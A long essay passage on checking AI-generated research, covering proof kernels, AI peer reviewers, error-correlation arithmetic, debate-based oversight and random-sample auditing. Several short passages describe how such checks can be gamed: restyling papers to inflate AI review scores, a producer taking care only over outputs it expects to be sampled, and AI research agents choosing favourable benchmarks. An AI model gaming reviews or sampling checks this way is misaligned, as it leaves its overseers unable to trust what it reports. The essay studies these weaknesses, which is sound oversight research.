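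The experiment shows that the method can work on small problems, but it gives little idea of how well it would work on research, where nobody knows the answer in advance. The exercises used familiar methods, and the fish surveys came from a simple simulation. The designers tested the system themselves and knew what assumptions to expect. They also did not measure how often reviewers approve bad assumptions. They could do this by planting false assumptions in some proofs and counting how many reviewers notice, as the *BMJ* did with errors in medical papers.

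### Does writing an assumption down make it safer?

Most of these systems use a language model to translate words into logic, and the solver or kernel can't correct a mistranslation. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a solver can then make an answer look more rigorous without making it more accurate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen proved that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation in every case.

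Comparing several translations catches some mistakes. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. But translations can agree and still be wrong. All ten of Amazon's wrong approvals came after three translations of the answer had agreed, though errors in the rules may explain some of them.

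Much scientific writing also has only partial logical structure. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves some conditions in ordinary language for a language model to judge, then uses a solver to combine the results. This covers more documents, but part of the verdict again depends on the language model's judgment.

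Supporters can reply that every argument rests on assumptions, and that people can dispute an assumption more easily once it is written down. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) offers some evidence for this. It reports that putting derivations into Lean exposed conditions that scientists usually leave unstated, such as that a quantity they divide by is not zero. Lean exposes these conditions because a proof checker rejects a deduction until every assumption it needs is stated.

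Software can also find conflicts between explicit rules. Ryanair's policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. The language model turned the first sentence into a rule without exceptions. When a test question concerned a passenger the airline had refused to let board, the solver reported that two rules contradicted each other and identified them, so a person could correct the mistake. Another sentence in the policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who still took the flight can claim it. Somebody had to decide what that sentence meant, because translating it into logic couldn't resolve the ambiguity.

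The coffee task shows how explicit assumptions help people compare two answers. Claude estimated about 22 minutes and GPT between 30 and 32. Both assumed that coffee loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room, and both proved their results, but only GPT's model included the heat stored in the mug. Someone choosing between the estimates can start with that difference and settle the question by measuring the coffee's temperature as it cools.

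The reply is weaker if few scientists can read the assumptions. Medvedev and colleagues expect researchers to need fluency in Lean or a similar language, which most don't have. They also propose databases of assumptions that experts have certified, so that scientists wouldn't have to review the same ones repeatedly. A mistake in a certified assumption would affect every argument that used it.

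## The view that AI reviewers should check AI research

An *AI reviewer* is a language model, or a group of them, that looks for errors in research. It reads the work as written, so nobody has to translate it into logic, and scientists can understand its comments without learning Lean. It can question what a proof checker takes as given, such as the choice of data or the design of an experiment. It can also review every paper, including the code and supplementary files that human referees often have no time to open.

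*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gives an example from a molecular simulation paper that came with its code. The AI reviewer quoted the line of code that solves the method's main equation, along with a warning in the software's documentation that this routine can fail on certain inputs. It reported that the routine did fail on such an input and that the paper described no safeguard.

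### A review for every paper at a conference

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, where an AI system worked alongside the human reviewers. Biswas and colleagues report that it reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits. At five hours per paper, human reviewers would have needed about 57 working years in total.

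The system checked each paper in five stages for errors in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The review contained no score or recommendation to accept or reject.

Biswas and colleagues measured how many errors the system catches by having a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given one prompt asking for a review. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on exaggerated or misplaced claims of significance (45%). The *BMJ*'s human reviewers found only about a third of the major errors planted in their papers, but those errors were of different kinds, so the comparison is rough. The AAAI-26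 figures also don't measure false alarms.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. About half of the reviewers and chairs thought the AI review had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI system and chose whether to answer, so their views on AI in general may have affected the results. An interview in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* similarly suggests that AI is good at noticing when a number in a table differs from the one in the text, but weaker at judging whether a result is new or important.

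### AI reviews against those of paid experts

Most studies compare AI with busy volunteers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares it with much stronger human reviewers. Its 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, and former journal editors said the reviews were among the best they had seen.

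Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, first with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, then with a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one. It ranked the two reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and sources, and gave each review a score from 0 to 10. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former editors also judged ten random pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI model.

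GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, and its choice in the other two depended on the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. A separate audit checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of claims from the AI reviews (5.5%), compared with 152 in 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). King and Worthington found no invented sources in the AI reviews.

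An AI judge might rate reviews higher because they are written in AI prose or because they are long. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews cover more of the points human reviewers raise than a single human review does, but that most of this advantage disappears after controlling for length. King and Worthington tested for both biases. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their lead among reviews of similar length and after the human reviews had been rewritten in the AI's style.

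Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects other objections. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model devised the areas on which GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The last matters most for checking research. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review seemed more useful but not whether its criticisms were right. The audit partly addresses this, but it counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so it could miss a false statement about the wider field.

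King and Worthington cite two other studies from 2026 with opposite results. In a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because an editor may prefer a clear review that covers fewer points.

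*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* offers a more detailed comparison. In it, 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms of papers in their own fields, judging whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence from the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
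| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but also raised more points that mattered. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine. Many of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's conventions or losing track of material in long papers. King and Worthington's AI reviews look much more accurate, perhaps partly because their audit would have missed some mistakes about subfield conventions and partly because they used a newer model.

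None of these comparisons of real reviews measures how many serious errors each reviewer missed, because nobody had a complete list of the papers' errors. King and Worthington also did not test whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews. Turner concludes that their results support using AI to help authors revise, and that an accountable editor should still decide what to publish.

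### Counterexamples to theorems

In mathematics, an AI reviewer can sometimes prove that it has found an error. Suppose a paper claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every natural number *n*. The formula gives primes for *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This counterexample refutes the claim, and a reader can check it without trusting the reviewer.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues used this method on papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work before peer review. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from each paper and searched for counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified the error by severity. Gehrunger describes the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

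| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| The intention is clear, but the theorem fails as written | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| A major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row represents about 39 papers in the first group and two in the second. If the rate of major errors had stayed at 5.95%, about eight papers in the second group would have had them, and chance would produce two or fewer only about 1% of the time. The share of papers with no counterexample also rose by far more than chance could plausibly explain. The lower rate of errors that GPT-6.1 Sol found in the newer papers is therefore almost certainly not due to chance, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it.

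Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. Colleagues have told him they do this, and by August more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use. He also suggests that some of the newer papers were partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. If so, the papers may be no more reliable than before. Also, authors who check their drafts with the same model remove only the errors it can find. Experts could help settle the question by reading a sample from both groups, since they don't depend on the model to find errors.

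The figures also leave out faulty proofs of true theorems, and false theorems whose counterexamples are too hard to find.

### How many alarms are right?

If few papers contain serious errors, even an accurate reviewer may raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers (2%) are flawed, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the flawed papers but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 18 flawed papers and 49 sound ones, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, would be correct.

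In general, if a fraction *p* of papers are flawed, and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of its alarms that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table gives this share for a reviewer that catches 90% of flawed papers.

| Papers that are flawed | 5% of sound papers flagged | 1% of sound papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
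| 6% | 53% | 85% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |

Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of alarms that are correct more than catching every flaw would. If the first reviewer caught all 20 flawed papers, still only 20 of its 69 alarms (29%) would be correct.

These false-alarm rates may be too low. In King and Worthington's audit, 5.5% of the AI reviews' claims were wrong. If each review makes eight claims and the mistakes are independent, about 36% of reviews contain at least one wrong claim. Not every wrong claim casts doubt on the whole paper, but an organiser who rejected papers over any criticism would turn away a lot of sound work.

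An AI reviewer can save time even if most of its alarms are false. People would have to examine 67 papers instead of 1,000, which at five hours a paper would take 335 hours instead of 5,000. If they settled each alarm correctly, they would find 18 of the 20 flawed papers. The other two would be among the 933 papers that nobody had read, so the lack of an alarm would not prove a paper correct. People might also start to dismiss alarms after seeing about three false ones for every true one.

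Models that give an overall verdict on a paper can have the opposite fault of accepting too many. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. Conferences reject many papers that contain no error, so this doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed, but a reviewer that accepts every paper avoids false alarms without catching any errors.

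### Scores that depend on style

People can also mislead AI reviewers. Ananya (2026) reports in the *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that authors can boost the scores these tools give and that the tools' feedback lacks variety.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found both problems. They compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They also had a language model rewrite papers before several AI reviewers scored them. The rewriting could raise scores significantly, although it changed the style and not the scientific results. Human reviewers may also prefer well-written papers, but an author can test many versions on an AI reviewer before submitting one. Baumann and colleagues conclude that people should not yet use AI systems to produce reviews.

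Their results count most against using an AI reviewer's score to decide which papers to accept. A reviewer that has to name a specific error is harder to sway with better prose, because rewording a false theorem doesn't remove its counterexamples. But a rewrite could make an error harder to notice, for example by describing a doubtful step vaguely. Researchers could measure this effect by planting the same error in plain and polished versions of a paper.

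### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second AI reviewer costs little to run, so organisers might have two models read each paper and act if either finds a flaw. If each model misses 20% of flaws, both will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when their misses are independent, but 20% when they miss exactly the same flaws, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing.

Most real pairs will be somewhere between these cases. If the misses have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the share that both miss is

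0.04 + 0.16*r*.

If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12%, three times the 4% they would miss if their errors were independent. The gap grows with more reviewers. Five independent reviewers would together miss 0.03% of flaws, while five that all missed the same flaws would miss 20%.

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Some hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs.

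Six of the versions never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently. The students had worked separately, but they had difficulty with the same parts of the problem.

Language models may have more in common than those students did, because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model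 may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

There is similar evidence for reviews of papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that pairs of criticisms by different AI models made the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs by different people. This measures agreement in what the models found, whereas the calculation above depends on what they missed. Another result in the study allows a rough estimate of that. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that a human reviewer had raised, and three together raised 46.3%. If the three had missed points independently, they would have raised 1 − (1 − 0.269)³ = 61%. Adding the second and third models therefore gave a little over half the improvement expected if their misses were independent.

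Some of the missed points were probably matters of taste that few reviewers would raise. But the result was similar for points that the scientists rated correct, significant and well evidenced. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of these, and three together raised 59.2%. If the three had missed points independently of each other, they would have been expected to raise 74%.

Models can share blind spots and still give very different scores. *Research Analysis* describes three AI reviewers that scored papers on a six-point scale and differed by three points or more on 49% of them. Their average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, so part of the difference came from some reviewers being stricter than others. An editor who saw them disagree could easily conclude that they were independent, even if they shared blind spots.

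Mixing different kinds of checker should help more. In the study of papers from Nature's family of journals, AI and human criticisms overlapped in 5.1% of pairs, not much more often than two people's criticisms did. Pairing a human reviewer with an AI reviewer therefore gives nearly as much variety as pairing two people. A program that reruns the analysis or a kernel that checks the proof also fails in different ways from a language model.

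### Findings that people can check

AI reviewers save people time only if people can quickly check whether the problems reported are real. This is easy when the reviewer gives a counterexample or quotes the paper next to the line of code that contradicts it. For other criticisms, researchers have tried having models argue with each other to direct a person to the point in dispute.

The simplest version is *critique*, in which one model points out faults in another's work and a person judges whether they are real. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with a model trained to criticise code. For naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, people preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the model did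 alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

A critique presents only one side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two models defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Suppose one model claims that Reinhart and Rogoff's average covers all 20 countries, and the other replies that the formula leaves out Denmark. The first can't defend its claim without showing that Denmark is in the range, so the person only has to check one cell. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one, because an opponent can keep asking about its weakest part.

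In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could quote from but the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one. Language-model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without such a text, including mathematics and programming, debate had mixed results compared with having the judge simply answer the question. Checking a research paper is often more like the tasks without a hidden text, since the judge can open the paper but may not be able to follow it.

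A debater can also win with an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this by having one model break its claim into smaller ones, while the other only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided small errors in the estimates don't change the answer. A long proof may not meet this condition, because a single false step can invalidate it.

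## The view that human attention should be rationed

Some researchers conclude that no single method of checking is enough. A proof kernel can't check whether the theorem it was given is the intended one, AI reviewers miss some of the same errors as each other, and people don't have time to read everything. These researchers would let software and AI systems check most of the output, while people make decisions at a few fixed points and read a sample of the rest. Their proposals differ mainly in the method for choosing what people read.

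### Who reads what?

*The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science*, a paper for an ICLR 2026 workshop, proposes first checking the claims that seem to need it most. It would identify them with prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection. In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome, such as whether a result will replicate, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Somebody still has to check some of the claims, or the bets never settle. The paper would also give each claim a status based on how deeply people or machines have checked it. AI-generated claims would start as provisional, with stated conditions for changing their status.

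Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, gives more weight to the stakes. Routine work would get automatic checks of consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect random samples and anything flagged as suspicious, and would review high-stakes claims in full. Agents would also have to stop for a person at times, for example when they move from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when their confidence drops below a set level, or when they have used a set amount of computing time. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter checks. Mo cites an evaluation of two AI research systems whose faults, such as choosing favourable benchmarks, were easy to overlook in the finished papers. People who sample such work therefore need its logs and code too.

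A third proposal would divide papers between AI and human reviewers by type of study. Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) is an interview with Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson of the university's School of Public Health, who would have AI review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys and systematic reviews. A journal would label these papers as AI-reviewed or publish them in a companion journal. People would review experiments, studies that follow subjects over time, and other complex work. They would also periodically review a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers and use any disagreements with the AI to recalibrate it. Patterson accepts that the AI-reviewed tier would partly be second-class, since the aim is to reward researchers for more rigorous studies.

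A rule based on the type of study is easy to apply but a poor guide to what is at stake. A systematic review, which gathers the existing studies on a question, can change how doctors treat thousands of patients. Many systematic reviews also include a meta-analysis, which pools the studies' results, and Maddock and Patterson would leave meta-analyses to people. Mo's rule avoids this problem, but somebody has to recognise a high-stakes claim before anyone has read the work closely.

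Nobody has tested any of these schemes at scale. Mo calls the proposals "starting points", and Patterson says AI reviews need further testing. AAAI-26 gave its main-track papers an AI review but kept the human reviews, so it doesn't show how many errors would be missed if people stopped reading most papers.

### How much can screening help?

Even a weak screen can make human checks much more productive. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, analyses a system that cheaply scores *K* items so that people can check the *B* most promising ones. If a fraction *p* of the items are worth checking, random selection makes that fraction of the checks useful. Screening can raise it to at most about

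*p* + 0.59√(*JK*/*B*),

where *J* measures, in bits, how much a score reveals about whether an item is worth checking.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 papers are worth checking and people have time to check 100. A perfect screen would have a *J* of about 0.08, but this one has a *J* of only 0.0001. Random selection would give one useful check on average, and this screen could give up to about seven. But the gain is large only if a few papers score far above the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain grows only logarithmically as the system screens more papers.

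An automatic screen can also flag work that doesn't need human attention. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a program that traces numbers in papers by nine AI research agents back to the results they are supposed to report. Most of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. When the program certified a number, it was usually right, but most of the numbers it couldn't certify were traceable too. People who skipped the certified numbers would still have to check many sound ones.

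Other errors are never flagged. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them. The ICLR workshop paper reports 21% recall for AI systems, though on a different set of errors. Together, the systems Litvak tested caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. People would find these only in papers they read for a reason other than a flag, which is a good argument for adding random samples to the flagged items, as Mo does.

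People may also need to spend more time checking research in some fields than in others. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks checks by whether passing them guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard they are to game. It places formal proof first and a language model judging its own output last. In August, before OpenAI released its mathematics papers, the survey found that most research by AI agents was in fields with weaker checks.

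### Four decisions for a person

Eigner and colleagues specify in much more detail what people should decide. Their procedure has five steps, with a human decision in all but the second:

1. A person states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any reading that matters. The system then freezes the list before any tool runs, so that it can't swap a claim for an easier one.
2. Several tools check each claim. The AI system writes each tool's code from the frozen wording, never from another tool's code, which might contain a misreading.
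3. The AI system translates each artefact back into a literal sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for *a* = 2, *b* = 3 only". A person reviews any inexact match and the readings chosen for ambiguous claims.
4. An auditor, which may be another AI system, compares the artefacts with the claims and records every difference. For each one, a person decides whether to try again, accept it with a label, openly change the claim or stop.
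5. A person accepts or rejects the final verdicts and decides what to change in the paper. The person also confirms borderline entries in a record of which decisions came from people and which from the AI system.

The tools should have different *grounds of trust*, such as formal proof and numerical calculation, in the hope that they fail in different cases. Eigner and colleagues treat this hope as an assumption, because Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs often fail together.

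The auditor is given the frozen claims, the source and the final artefacts, but not the reasoning of the AI system that built them. It also runs *perturbation tests*, which change one assumption, constant or piece of data and repeat the check. If the check still passes when the change should matter, the artefact did not use that item. Such a test would have exposed the error in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, because changing Belgium's growth figures would have left the average for high-debt countries the same, even though Belgium had high debt in many of the years they studied.

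Each claim then gets one of five verdicts, listed here from worst to best:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something other than the claim |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the two match, for example because the claim is ambiguous |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt to check the claim failed |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's |
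| Faithful | The checks found no difference from the claim |

If several verdicts apply to a claim, it gets the worst one. A changed statement ranks as worse than a failed proof because readers would mistake the changed statement for an answer to the author's question.

If there were thousands of claims to check, people would look first at those that had two possible readings or an inexact back-translation, and those for which the tools gave conflicting results, a refutation or no conclusive result. They would spend less time on claims that different kinds of tool had proved. Eigner and colleagues call this rule "not a guarantee", because the tools may all prove the same misreading of a claim.

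### One claim with two readings

On 21 October 2026, Eigner and colleagues tried the tool-checking part of the procedure on two claims, using Claude Opus 5.5 with the Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. One claim was that the largest value of *f*(*x*) = *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. This could mean exactly 0.37 or 0.37 after rounding, and one reading could be true and the other false, so the system checked them as separate claims.

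For every number *t*, *t* + 1 ≤ *e*ᵗ. Setting *t* = *x* − 1 gives *x* ≤ *e*ˣ⁻¹, and dividing by *e*ˣ gives *xe*⁻ˣ ≤ 1/*e*. The two sides are equal at *x* = 1, so the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. The exact reading is false and the rounded one is true. The Wolfram Language and Lean each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value at *x* = 1 but couldn't prove that no other *x* gives a larger one, so it reached no conclusion on either reading. A person still has to say which reading the author meant. If it was the exact one, the paper should print 1/*e* instead.

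All three tools confirmed the other claim, that 6 divides *n*³ − *n*. MATLAB did so by writing *n* as 6*k* + *r* and checking the six possible remainders. But the argument that these cases cover every number was only in a code comment, which MATLAB couldn't check. The back-translation flagged this step, so a person would know to check it.

The tools took 91 seconds in total, but Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on these claims, and they haven't measured how much human time the procedure needs or how many mismatches it catches. The same AI system wrote every tool's code and all the back-translations, so it could have made the same misreading three times. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating some audits with a different model or a person, and testing the procedure on claims whose correct verdicts are already known.

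### How many checks are enough?

People can check a random sample of outputs to estimate how many errors remain in the work they haven't read. Suppose a fraction *p* of all outputs contain an error, and people check *n* outputs and catch every error in them. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. For 300 outputs, the bound is about 1%.

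For example, Mo imagines a biology lab that asks an AI system for 10,000 variants of a compound, 1% of which exploit quirks in the data. If the lab tested 300 at random, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 bad ones.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only a fraction *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). With 300 checks and a catch rate of 60%, the bound is about 1.7%. The table shows roughly how many checks people must do without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level.

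| Error rate | Reviewers catch all errors | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

At five hours per paper, 300 checks take less than one working year, but 30,000 take 75.

The number of checks needed depends on the bound people want on the error rate and hardly at all on the number of outputs. Three hundred checks without an error support the same 1% bound for 10,000 papers as for ten million. This partly answers Monperrus's objection that a finite checker can't keep up with an infinite producer. But sampling only estimates how many papers are flawed, and a 1% error rate among ten million papers would leave 100,000 flawed papers unidentified.

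### When a clean sample misleads

The calculation gives every error the same weight, although some do much more harm than others. If one analysis in 10,000 contains a mistake that could kill patients, a random sample of 300 analyses has a 97% chance of containing no such mistake. People need to read the work where mistakes could do the most harm in full, whatever the sample shows.

People could instead use an agent's own confidence to decide which results to read, as one of Mo's checkpoints does. This works only if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that results given 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that calibration gets harder to test as models improve. If the number of checked answers multiplied by the error rate is below about one, no method can detect poor calibration. Testers need fewer answers if they choose which ones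 to check instead of sampling at random, but they still have to check some against the truth.

Errors also cluster. The sign error behind OpenAI's three retractions invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Clustering doesn't affect the bound if people draw each paper separately from the whole release. But they may try to save time by reading ten related papers from each of 30 groups. If the papers in a group are all right or all wrong together, this amounts to only 30 independent checks, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 10%. A sample from one month is also weak evidence about the next month's papers if the company has changed its model in between.

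Finally, the bound assumes that the unread outputs resemble the ones people read. A producer that knows which outputs people will check can take care over those and neglect the rest. People can prevent this by collecting all the outputs before drawing the sample with random numbers the producer can't predict. Triage is harder to protect, because authors can learn the screening criteria, and You's analysis assumes that nobody is trying to beat the screen. In the Texas A&M scheme, authors could also choose a type of study that goes to the AI reviewer. Patterson concedes that authors could game the system or flood it with AI-generated papers, but replies that journals already receive many formulaic AI-generated studies and that two tiers would at least contain them.

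## The view that people must still understand the result

A correct result can pass a kernel and a panel of AI reviewers without anyone understanding it, and some mathematicians would see little value in such a result. About a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, Jordan Ellenberg told the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof. "I just don't care that that exists," he said. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) explains that people who hold this view think the point of a proof is to produce understanding.

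### What readers do besides finding errors

Mathematicians often get more from a proof than from its theorem. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, give the example of forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in 1964 to prove a theorem in set theory. Hardly anyone understood it at first, but other researchers restated it in algebraic terms, connected it with familiar ideas and generalised it, until graduate students learned it routinely. If Cohen had released only a certificate that his theorem was true, set theorists would not have gained the technique. *Epistemic Value of Proof* criticises the idea that correctness is the ultimate goal of proof, because that idea makes automated systems look like the ideal provers.

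Benjamin Friedman objects in Proofs and Prompts to relying on a machine's verdict. He believes theorems verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until forced to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but mathematicians also sharpen their intuitions by doubting a claim and failing to refute it. For example, someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will probably see why two is the limit, while someone who reads only "proof accepted" will learn the limit without the reason for it.

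People with good intuitions may also notice when a statement is wrong. Friedman once described a problem to a famous mathematician, who worked out in one conversation which assumptions it needed, which had taken Friedman and his adviser months. But this requires understanding the objects in the statement, not the proof. A number theorist can judge Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis without reading any of the 17 million lines that prove it. The harder problem is how future experts will develop such intuitions. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, worries that fewer people will learn to judge research if machines do most of the work of producing it.

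Saunders is mainly concerned with responsibility. Authors used to know better than anyone where their arguments were weak, so referees and readers could question them. On 29 September 2026, nine senior mathematicians, including three Fields medalists, restated the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A week later OpenAI released its mathematics papers with "OpenAI" as the only author, so a reader who gets stuck in one has no named person to ask.

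### Proof as a social process

These arguments are much older than language models. When some computer scientists hoped to prove all important programs correct, De Millo and colleagues replied that even mathematicians don't come to believe theorems through formal logic. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, then circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers who believe it put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs, and each use makes people more confident in it.

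This process can fail, as their own example shows. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group gave way only after a third proof supported the Americans.

De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs could never go through such a process, because they are long and shallow and nobody would want to read them, so people would have to believe them blindly or not at all. They also argued that a program's requirements start out informal, so somebody has to translate them informally into a specification. They predicted that if anyone did build an automatic verifier, it would never report a real program as verified.

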